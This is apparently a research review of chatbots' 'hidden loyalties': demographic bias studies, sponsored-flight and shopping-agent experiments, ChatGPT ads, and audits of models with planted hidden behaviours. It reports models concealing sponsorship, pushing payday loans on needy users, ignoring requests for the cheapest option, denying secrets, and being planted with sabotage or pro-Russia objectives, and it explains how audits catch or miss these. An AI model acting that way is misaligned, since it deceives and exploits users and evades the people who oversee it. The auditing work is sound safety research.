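In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers took requests from the company's own users, changed only the name that the chatbot had for the user, and compared the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that names are a realistic cue because people often give theirs when they want help with an email, and ChatGPT can remember it in later conversations.

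The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of interactions, too many to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model compare the answers and look for harmful stereotypes. According to SmallBizTechnology's *OpenAI tackles bias in ChatGPT responses* (2024), the rate of harmful stereotypes was about 1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 0.1% for the newer GPT-4. Names generally had no effect on accuracy, but the differences that did appear could be crude. In one example, "John" got ten life hacks and "Amanda" got ten dinner recipes for busy weeknights.

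These rates depend on which answers the rating model scored as harmful, and its scores sometimes differed sharply from people's. When asked who the fastest man alive was, a chatbot told "Holly" about the Flash, a comic-book character, and "Khadijah" about the sprinter Usain Bolt. The rating model gave this pair 0.88 for harmful stereotyping, while the human raters' average was about zero. The researchers picked this example because the disagreement was so large, so it is little evidence of how often the rating model was wrong, but it does show how hard such answers are to judge. A chatbot can also give the same person two different answers to the same question, so a single pair can't show that the name caused the difference.

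For hidden loyalties, the bigger limitation is that the headline rate counts only stereotypes. If a chatbot recommended Bank A to every Amanda and Bank B to every John, the rating model might not flag the difference, because neither answer would contain a stereotype. A rate of 0.1% suggests that sexism and racism are rare in ordinary answers, but a model could still steer users by name more often than that.

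### Real conversations before a factual question

A past conversation contains many cues at once, including style, spelling, opinions and subject matter. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries talked to 21 chatbots and reported traits such as their age, sex and ethnicity. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns. The researchers placed each conversation before more than 500 questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, and recorded the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The correct answer never depended on who was asking. A typical question was whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor.

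Both models' answers changed depending on who had written the conversation. In some subject areas, they answered over half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. The researchers mention no correction for running so many tests, but chance would produce only about five significant results in 100, so it can't easily explain a rate above 50%.

For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", not its final answers. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 71% to 70% could count as answering differently, even if every user would have read "yes". For the medical and legal questions, they also chose the versions each model was least certain about, where a small influence has the most effect. The share of sensitive questions is therefore useful for detecting an influence, but it is a poor measure of how much that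 influence matters.

Some differences were consistent in direction. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, and both recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. The largest average salary difference by ethnicity or gender was just over $400, which Kearney and colleagues call relatively small.

### The reply: small gaps between groups

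*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this experiment with three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B), using PRISM and 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. It recorded the models' actual answers. Many gaps between groups were still significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the significant salary gaps between the two groups furthest apart averaged only $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no subjects, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for law to 2.5 for benefits. The largest was 4.9 points, which means the two groups furthest apart got different answers to about 2.5 questions out of 50.

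Individual conversations mattered much more. Two of them could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000. This is a dramatic contrast with $360, but it sets a maximum against an average. The researchers' comparison of pairs of PRISM users is fairer. The table shows how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were, on average, for two different people:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
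|---|---|---|
| **Same demographic group** | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| **Different groups** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people in the same group who talked about the same topic got recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A change of group adds between $3 and $14 to that difference, and a change of topic adds between $173 and $184. Topic has a much larger effect than demographics here, but most of the variation comes from neither.

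The researchers also checked whether a model could work out who had written a conversation. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than the three in the main experiment, to guess seven traits from each PRISM conversation. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which here amounts to the percentage of correct guesses:

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
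| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline on only two traits and never guessed that anyone was 55 or over. Probes trained on the internal activity of Llama and Gemma did better than guessing in some later layers but were still weak. These results are consistent with the better ones that Zaman and Garimella got from much longer ChatGPT histories. A loyalty keyed to an inferred trait would be poorly targeted in a first conversation and could become more accurate as the chatbot stored more conversations.

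### How a topic can stand in for a group

If the models mostly couldn't tell who the users were, something else must explain much of the difference between conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted regressions with many possible predictors, including demographics, emotion, politeness, readability and topic, and found that topics were generally the strongest. On the second dataset, where most people had started from one of 560 ready-made prompts, the full set of predictors explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Some links make no obvious sense. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

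A topic can produce a gap between groups even if the model has no idea which group anyone belongs to. Let *P*(*k* | A) be the share of group A's conversations that are about topic *k*, and let *s*ₖ be the average salary that the model recommends after that topic. If nothing else matters, the gap between groups A and B is:

gap = Σₖ [*P*(*k* | A) − *P*(*k* | B)] × *s*ₖ

Suppose that 15% of young people's conversations and 5% of older people's are about job hunting, and that this topic lowers the recommended salary by $2,000 compared with any other. The salaries recommended to young people will then average $200 less than those recommended to older people, even though the model has not inferred anyone's age. In the earlier notation, this is the shortcut from cue to answer, *c* → *a*. The topic is a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for a trait because the two are correlated.

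The PRISM conversations contain this kind of pattern. Younger users talked more about job hunting and got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary users got more liberal answers to political questions, and they talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, a topic that tends to produce such answers. But Kearney and colleagues used the same conversations with different models and more statistical controls, and found that older users got the lower salary recommendations. Because the age gap changed direction between studies, it probably doesn't reflect a stable preference for either age group.

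Topic also explains only a small part of the group differences. When the researchers added it to their regressions, the influence of demographic features typically fell by only 14%. The rest could come from writing style, differences within broad topics, or inferences about the user that the tests didn't detect. In related work, Tonneau and colleagues found that readability also predicted the answers, but only weakly, and that different cues to the same trait can lead to different conclusions.

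Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases that might come from stated or inferred characteristics of the user, and to be fair to every group, but this simple fix mostly failed. The number of significant differences fell from 13 to one on political questions but didn't change for benefits or salaries, where the average gaps rose slightly. We would expect this if topics, rather than the models' guesses about the user, caused many of those gaps.

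The reply is also limited by its use of three fairly small models to give the advice, and by asking each question after a conversation about something unrelated. Averaging over 50 questions would also hide a narrow loyalty. If a model always gave one group the opposite answer to a single question but treated everyone alike on the other 49, the average gap would be just two percentage points, which is smaller than the average gap on benefits.

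### How strong is the evidence for each cue?

| Cue | Is there a difference? | How large is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect, one text at a time | Yes, in nearly every model tested | Small to moderate; 5 to 7 percentage points in the artificial court cases |
| Dialect, two texts side by side | Yes | Often large, and close to total in some forced choices |
| Name | Yes, on some requests | Harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases for GPT-4 |
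| One past conversation | Yes, on over half the questions for some groups and subjects | Usually a few hundred dollars or a few percentage points between groups; much more between individuals |

The evidence for dialect is the most consistent, but it mostly concerns judgements about other people. The name study is the closest to ordinary use, but its low rate covers only one kind of harm. On conversation history, Kearney and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found significant differences between groups and salary gaps of a few hundred dollars. They differ on whether the model is responding to who the user is. For a single short conversation, the evidence suggests it is mostly responding to what the user talked about.

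## Do inferred traits change whose interests a model serves?

In simulations, inferred traits do change whose interests a model serves. The gaps in the last section had no obvious beneficiary, but when a model recommends a more expensive flight, someone gets the extra money. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a user's apparent wealth affects such recommendations, and only one of them gave the models a sponsor to favour. In both, most models steered wealthier users towards higher prices, though not necessarily for the same reason.

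### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models play a travel assistant on a booking website. Each trial had four steps:

1. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, picked at random, and softly told the model to favour them.
2. A customer asked for a flight to Mumbai. The prompt added one detail about the customer, such as being a neurosurgeon or working in a warehouse.
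3. The model saw two flights from New York, both in economy and at similar times. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699.
4. The model recommended one of them.

The prompt gave the customer's job or circumstances but not their wealth, so the models had to infer it. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the newest tested, and their makers have all released newer models since.

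Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Individual models varied enormously. These are the rates when the models reasoned before answering:

| Model | Customer seemed poor | Customer seemed well off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 2% at most |
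| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 65% |
| Three Llama models | 24–43% | 50–80% |
| Three DeepSeek models | 29–35% | 81–97% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 96% |

Claude did worse when it answered without reasoning. Averaged over trials with and without reasoning, it recommended the sponsored flight to 27% of the poorer customers. Across all the models, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poorer customers by 9 points, though the drop could be due to chance.

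The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The introduction lists rates of 74% for well-off customers and 27% for poor ones. The results section lists an overall rate of 37% and a gap of 57 points, which implies about 65.5% and 8.5%. Those numbers match the 65% and 8% in the appendix, so the table uses them. The results section also lists a rate of 0% for poor customers, which can't be right if the overall rate and the gap are correct.

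### Was it the customer's wealth?

The 15.5-point average gap is weaker evidence about wealth than it looks, because Wu and colleagues also gave the two groups different reasons for travelling. The well-off customers wanted to see friends, go to a concert or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with an emergency, such as a relative whose care had fallen through. A model might pick the cheap, practical option for anyone in an emergency.

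The sponsored flight was also always the more expensive one. A model that associates rich people with expensive flights would produce the same gap, even if it gave the sponsor's interests no more weight when the customer was rich. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could make the sponsored flight the cheaper one in half of the trials.

A further experiment gives better evidence that wealth matters. Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn, then fitted this equation:

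log [*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β* (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) ÷ *w* + *γ* *r* *c*ₛ

*P* is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, *c*ₛ is that flight's price, *c*ₙ is the other flight's price, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The *β* term measures the weight the model gives to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and the *γ* term measures the weight it gives to the website's income. An extra $700 is 70% of a customer's wealth if they have $1,000, but 0.7% if they have $100,000. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was much less consistent.

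*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of customers with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few points. So the model recommended the sponsored flight mainly to customers who seemed able to afford it, and largely ignored the commission. An assistant trying to maximise the website's income would have responded more to the commission.

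Maier and colleagues also ran the main experiment on ten open models. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to the well-off customers, although only three of the gaps were individually significant. They copied the original prompts, so their replication has the same problem with concerts and emergencies.

The intercept *α* for GPT-3.5 Turbo probably didn't replicate, although the general pattern did. The replication presents its value of 0.81 as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers appear to be on different scales. The new one is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, whereas the original seems to be a probability already. For example, the original table gives Claude 4.5 Opus an *α* of zero, and Claude's rate in that test was close to 0%, whereas zero log-odds would imply 50%.

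### What the models left out

In a second experiment, the customer asked by name to book the cheaper, non-sponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. GPT-5.1 did so in over 90% of trials when it reasoned first. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 66% of the poorer customers and 93% of the well-off ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so more often for the poorer customers (53%) than for the well-off ones (31%), so not all models promote the sponsored flight less to people who seem poor.

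The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the best record on recommendations, did not disclose it at least 95% of the time. The prompts contained no instruction to conceal the sponsorship.

These concealment rates depend heavily on which model scores the answers. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues had three models score the same 1,000 replies from their own replication, two flagged concealed sponsorship in about a third of them and the other in only 5%. The rate of sponsored recommendations in the main experiment also ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the scorer.

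The most worrying results involve payday loans, short-term loans at very high interest. Wu and colleagues told the models to promote two such lenders when the models believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. The users were short of money for things like rent or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned the lenders, but every other model tested promoted them more than 60% of the time, even though the user's need for money was explicit.

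### Can an instruction prevent it?

Wu and colleagues found that telling models to act only in the customer's interest helped with many models, but not all. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Customers had more success. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table to the customer's message, the average rate across the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The title of their paper attributes the drop to the table, but the same request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Another request asked for the cheapest acceptable flight and no discussion of sponsorship, and it reduced the rate to 2.4% without a table. The price instruction may therefore explain most of the drop. The choice was also made easier because the model had only two flights to choose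 from, one about twice the price of the other.

### Shopping agents without a sponsor

The $198 gap in Claude Opus 4.8's flight suggestions, mentioned in the first section, comes from *Et Tu, Brute?* by Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026). They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models acting as personal shopping agents and did not tell the agents to favour any seller.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each had one of two values on five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once, so the users included an executive in financial trouble and an hourly worker with a high net worth. The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights, health insurance plans or computer science PhD programmes, and recommended five. The request was either neutral or asked for the cheapest option, the best one, or one within a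 set limit, such as a flight under $200.

The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the average prices that the agent recommended to users with high and low finances:

Δ = E[*p* | high finances] − E[*p* | low finances]

Here *p* is the average price of the five recommendations, and E is the expected value. Each group had the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods, so a gap must come from the information about finances. The gap shows that the agent treats the groups differently, but not whether this harms anyone.

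In some trials, the agent could look up the user's profile. In others, it could only read the user's emails. This table gives the gaps for five of the models, averaged over all four kinds of request:

| Model | Insurance per month, with profile | Flights, with profile | Flights, two emails | Flights, all ten emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $198 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $177 | $175 | $91 |
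| GPT-5 | $191 | $107 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $92 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $56 | $13 | $13 | $5 |

The other models were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and three sizes of Qwen3.5. Eight of the 13 models tested recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. As with the sponsored flights, newer models than these are now in use.

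Priyanshu and colleagues describe all these results as steering by inferred wealth, but the largest gaps they highlight come from trials in which the agent could look up the user's finances. The email trials are closer to a test of an inferred trait. With the full inbox, the flight gap was about a third as large on average. The inference was still easy, because one email about a tax return mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. An agent that saw only the subject lines, which were the same for every user, showed no significant gap.

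Most agents looked up the user's finances, although the request didn't require it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did so in every trial with a profile. GPT-5-nano did so in 87% of trials but barely changed its flight recommendations. An auditor who only checked which data an agent had opened would therefore learn little about how the agent used it.

### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

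A rich traveller might be happy to pay for a direct flight or a better seat, but a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight has ruled that out. When wealthy users made this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost $336 on average. When low-income users made it, the average was $128. The gap is therefore:

$336 − $128 = $208

Each figure is an average over five recommended flights, so even a perfectly obedient agent's average would be above $91, the price of the cheapest flight. But about a quarter of the 200 flights cost less than $200, so the agent could easily have found five of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly didn't do what wealthy users asked.

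When users asked for the cheapest option, the price gap between rich and poor users was $208 for one model, $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. In their discussion, Priyanshu and colleagues mistakenly describe the $208 as how much more than the cheapest option users' options cost. Claude had the largest flight gap overall, but it mostly followed the instruction to choose the cheapest option when users gave it.

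A $200 limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that reduction comes from the limit itself, because flights start at $91 and an agent that stays within the limit can't produce a gap of more than $109, however differently it treats the groups.

When wealthy users asked for something cheap, the agents rarely said they had weighed the price against anything else, and in most cases they didn't mention that a cheaper option existed.

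### Why hiding a user's job can widen the gap

Keeping sensitive information from the agent is an unreliable remedy, because it can widen the gaps. Priyanshu and colleagues blocked one attribute at a time. Blocking finances reduced the flight gaps to between −$11 and $17. When they blocked employment, the flight and insurance gaps each widened in 12 of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap, for example, rose from $284 to $317.

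The largest increase that the researchers highlight is for GPT-5.5, but they report it inconsistently. In the introduction and the full results, blocking employment data raised the insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171. Elsewhere, they say that blocking employment or neighbourhood data raised it by 40% to $151, which would be an increase of only 24%. The full results give $131 with neighbourhood data blocked, and $151 is the average of $131 and $171. The correct figure for employment is almost certainly $171.

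The researchers suspect that the agents put more weight on finances once they couldn't see the user's job. To see how that could happen, suppose an agent bases its guess about wealth 60% on finances, 20% on employment and 20% on everything else, and recommends flights $200 more expensive to someone who looks rich in every respect than to someone who looks poor in every respect.

- **Nothing blocked.** Finances account for 60% of the $200, so the discrimination gap is $120.
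- **Employment blocked.** Finances now make up 60 of the remaining 80 points, or 75%, and the gap rises to $150.
- **Finances blocked.** The rich and poor groups contain the same mix of jobs and neighbourhoods, so the agent can't tell them apart and the gap is zero.

The gap grows in the second case because the agent no longer sees jobs that contradict the finances, such as the executive in financial trouble. Such contradictions could also explain why two emails often produced a larger gap than ten. With a two-email limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. With the full inbox, it also read about jobs and neighbourhoods, which contradicted the finances half the time.

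The third case is a reason for caution about the study's most encouraging result, that the gap fell to about zero when finances were blocked. The researchers had made finances independent of everything else in the profile, so the gap had to fall that far however the agent used the other attributes. But real executives are usually richer than real hourly workers. In the simple model, the agent can guess wealth from the attributes that remain, so someone who looks rich in every respect still gets flights $200 more expensive than someone who looks poor in every respect, whichever attribute is blocked. Discrimination law has long faced the same problem, that removing a trait leaves its proxies. Blocking financial data might reduce the gap for real users, but this experiment can't show by how much.

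### Disloyalty or good service?

Some of the behaviour could be good service. For neutral requests, the agents tended to offer wealthy users direct flights and better cabins, and low-income users affordable insurance and fully funded PhD programmes. Many users would want that. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether a more expensive recommendation makes anyone worse off unless the user has an explicit preference.

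Most of the shift was towards more expensive products, though. When users made a neutral request, the agent's recommendations of flights and insurance plans were 36 percentile points higher in the price ranking if it knew the user was wealthy. They were only 2.4 points lower if it knew the user was poor, which could be chance. An agent that only matched products to budgets might have shifted its recommendations by similar amounts for both groups, unless its default recommendations were already cheap.

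The users were also artificial. They were all either rich or in financial trouble, their emails were unusually revealing, and each made a single request. Real inboxes are messier, which could weaken the effect, but a real agent may also have years of information to use.

Better seats can't explain why the models favored the sponsored flights, because the sponsored and unsponsored options were similar economy tickets. The airlines also changed from trial to trial, as in the seller swap suggested in the first section, so a preference for one carrier can't alone explain the result.

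Each study therefore shows a different half of a hidden loyalty. In Wu and colleagues' study, models sacrificed the customer's money to benefit a sponsor, often without saying so, but only because of an instruction that anyone with access to the system prompt could read. In Priyanshu and colleagues' study, models' behavior depended on a trait that the user didn't mention in the request, but there was no instruction to use the trait and no beneficiary. The sponsored flight results may show some of that dependence too, since the system prompts contained nothing about wealth.

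An attacker who wanted a model to push an expensive product on wealthy users might only have to make it favour the product, because many models already adjust their recommendations to what they think the user can afford. Exploiting poor users would usually mean overcoming that tendency, although the payday loan results suggest that it does little to protect them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. Google has also put ads in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results.

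The ads appear on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI says it doesn't show them to accounts identified as belonging to people under 18, so its age prediction system may determine whether some users see ads.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that answers "remain independent and unbiased". The company says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. However, a separate language model interprets the conversation and nominates possible ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

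*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. OpenAI also says that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. Battelle is sceptical of these pledges because OpenAI reserves the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

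If OpenAI's description is accurate, ChatGPT differs from the travel assistant in the sponsored-flight study, which generated its answers from a prompt that named the sponsors. That study isn't evidence that ads influence ChatGPT's answers. But any company that builds a shopping assistant on somebody else's model can name sponsors in its prompt, and OpenAI's promise doesn't cover that. Keeping ads separate also wouldn't stop a model from recommending more expensive products to users who seem rich, since the shopping agents did that without any ads.

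Outsiders have begun to examine the advice itself. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The ChatGPT and Gemini sessions were logged out and had no history. This made them easier to compare, but it also meant the chatbots had almost no information about the customer, so the audit couldn't have found a recommendation that depended on who was asking.

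## Can auditors find a loyalty that was planted on purpose?

Auditors can sometimes find a planted loyalty, but mostly when they already know roughly what to look for. In one of the most successful published audits, the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. Without a hint like that, an automated auditor using ordinary chat found planted behaviours in about a third of its attempts.

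These results come from test models in which researchers planted a specific behaviour, so they can score an audit by whether it finds that behaviour. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial chatbot can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the audit missed it.

Some of the audits are *black-box*, meaning the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a *white-box* audit, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity.

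### The first auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model without telling them its hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score well with the automated graders used in training. Three of the four teams identified the objective.

That result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one objective. A human team also can't repeat the audit, because it knows the answer after the first attempt. Later researchers mostly replaced human teams with AI auditors, which can start fresh hundreds of times.

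### A secret about the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) audited models that behaved as if they knew the user's gender. One model answered every question as if a woman had asked it, and another as if a man had. When asked directly, the models usually denied knowing the user's gender.

Asking the model directly about a hidden loyalty fails because it gives the same denial whichever gender it has assumed for the user. Its answers to ordinary questions reveal more, but advice that happens to suit a woman doesn't look suspicious to a reader.

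The auditor was another language model, less than half the size of the models it audited. It saw one exchange at a time and made one guess. In some trials it also got white-box evidence, which comes from inside the audited model. One method for getting this evidence, the logit lens, translates the activity in a model's middle layers into the closest words. In one example, the model wrote that it had no information about the user's gender, while the words from its middle layers pointed clearly to a woman. The researchers chose their clearest examples, but white-box evidence also raised the auditor's success rate over the whole set. The same kind of evidence from an unmodified model didn't help.

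Two black-box methods did even better, each succeeding more than 90% of the time. In one, the auditor wrote the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation.

With only two possible answers, blind guessing would succeed half the time. If the auditor really learned the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guessed in the rest, then:

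success rate = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

A success rate of 90% therefore means *k* is 80%. That is still impressive, but Cywiński and colleagues had told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty wouldn't know whether to ask about gender, race, age or politics, or whether there was a secret at all.

These models also didn't infer anything from the user's writing. The inferred trait *t̂* was the same for every user, so the auditor had no cue to find, and nobody benefited from the assumption.

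Finding that a model does infer the user's gender is no evidence of a loyalty, because Chen and colleagues used probes to show that an ordinary chatbot can do this too. The auditor would have to show that the inference changes the model's advice in somebody's favour.

### Fifty-six models and no hint

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave their auditor much less help. They assembled 56 test models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours ranged from flattering every user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

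The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model at length and then listed ten guesses about what was hidden. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
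| Many prompts that made the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second model wrote the prompts for the three most successful tools, in batches of up to 100. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. The agent did not try raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

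Raw continuation isn't available in an ordinary chat window. So although the best tools count as black-box, an outsider testing a commercial chatbot would often be limited to something like the first row of the table.

Success rates also varied widely around the 58.0% average. On two of the four versions of the models, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs. Each version covers the same 14 behaviours, so the rate on the other two must have averaged about 31%. On the hardest version, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent do worse than chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. We don't know which version most resembles a loyalty that a capable attacker would plant.

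More evidence often failed to help because the agent misread it. One model became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The other auditor described this in its summaries, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might avoid some of these mistakes.

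The scoring was also generous. The agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model had something planted in it. The success rates therefore don't show how often such an agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing planted in it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on false alarms. A human and an automated agent looked for models that tried to sabotage Anthropic. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This was easier than finding a hidden loyalty because the saboteurs made no effort to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

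### A loyalty to Russia and a soft spot for Anthropic

Two of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench matter most here, and one of them is a geopolitical loyalty to Russia. This loyalty depends on the topic, and the model treats all users alike. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often failed to bring it out, which left the auditing agent little chance of identifying it.

The loyalty may also have been faint in some versions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened a smaller set of AuditBench models before using them, with criteria fixed in advance. On prompts designed to bring out its planted behaviour, a model had to show that behaviour more than half the time, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 models passed. The loyal one failed, perhaps because its loyalty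 was too weak or because the prompts missed it. An auditor who cleared that model would have had some excuse. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more often than the unmodified model did.

The other behaviour, "contextual optimism", depends on who the user is. The model gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it could make the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent made the same claim, got the praise, and compared it with the answers other users received.

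This is the best evidence that an auditor can discover a condition about the user without knowing it beforehand. But the users state their employer, so the cue is explicit. The praise also benefits nobody in particular, so the behavior isn't a loyalty.

### Searching for the behaviour instead of the trigger

Kane and colleagues proposed an audit that doesn't require the auditor to find the activation condition. The auditor retrains a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allows only a small, random share *p* of its adjustable numbers to change. The idea is that a model with a hidden tendency to behave that way will pick it up more readily than one without. The score is:

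*R* = *e*ₚ ÷ *e*₁

Here *e*ₚ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited retraining, and *e*₁ is how strongly it does so after full retraining, when all the adjustable numbers may change. A score near 1 means the limited retraining worked almost as well as the full retraining.

In one test, the researchers used Qwen3.6-35B, an ordinary open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Others had found this behaviour only through a large search for unusual prompts. With *p* at 5%, the score for false claims about running code was 0.64. The score was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search hadn't found.

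The method also distinguished all seven AuditBench models that passed the check from an ordinary model. One of these models praises Anthropic researchers. The retraining examples for that test endorsed everyday proposals that the evidence contradicted, such as keeping a bookshop window display that had reduced visitor numbers. The published examples don't mention Anthropic, so the auditor could detect a difference without naming the favoured group.

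That could shorten the search for a loyalty keyed to an inferred trait. In the earlier example, an auditor who could ignore the twenty groups of users would have 300 combinations to test instead of 6,000. But Kane and colleagues haven't shown that this works for loyalties, because they left out the one loyal model after it failed their check.

The comparison with an ordinary model shows that the seven models were different, but not that the method can identify the hidden behaviour in each. A separate experiment tested this on five simpler models, and the method identified the behaviour in four. To use the method, an auditor must already suspect the behaviour and be able to retrain the model, which most outsiders can't do with a commercial chatbot. Kane and colleagues say they didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

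They did try older techniques on the five simpler models, including writing the start of the model's answer. That technique had worked more than 90% of the time on the gender models, but in these tests, models with hidden behaviours and models without them produced admissions at indistinguishable rates.

### DeepSeek and the missing answer key

When auditors test a real model, they can't check their findings against a record of what, if anything, was planted. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive in China, but that finding alone doesn't establish whether anyone planted the behavior on purpose.

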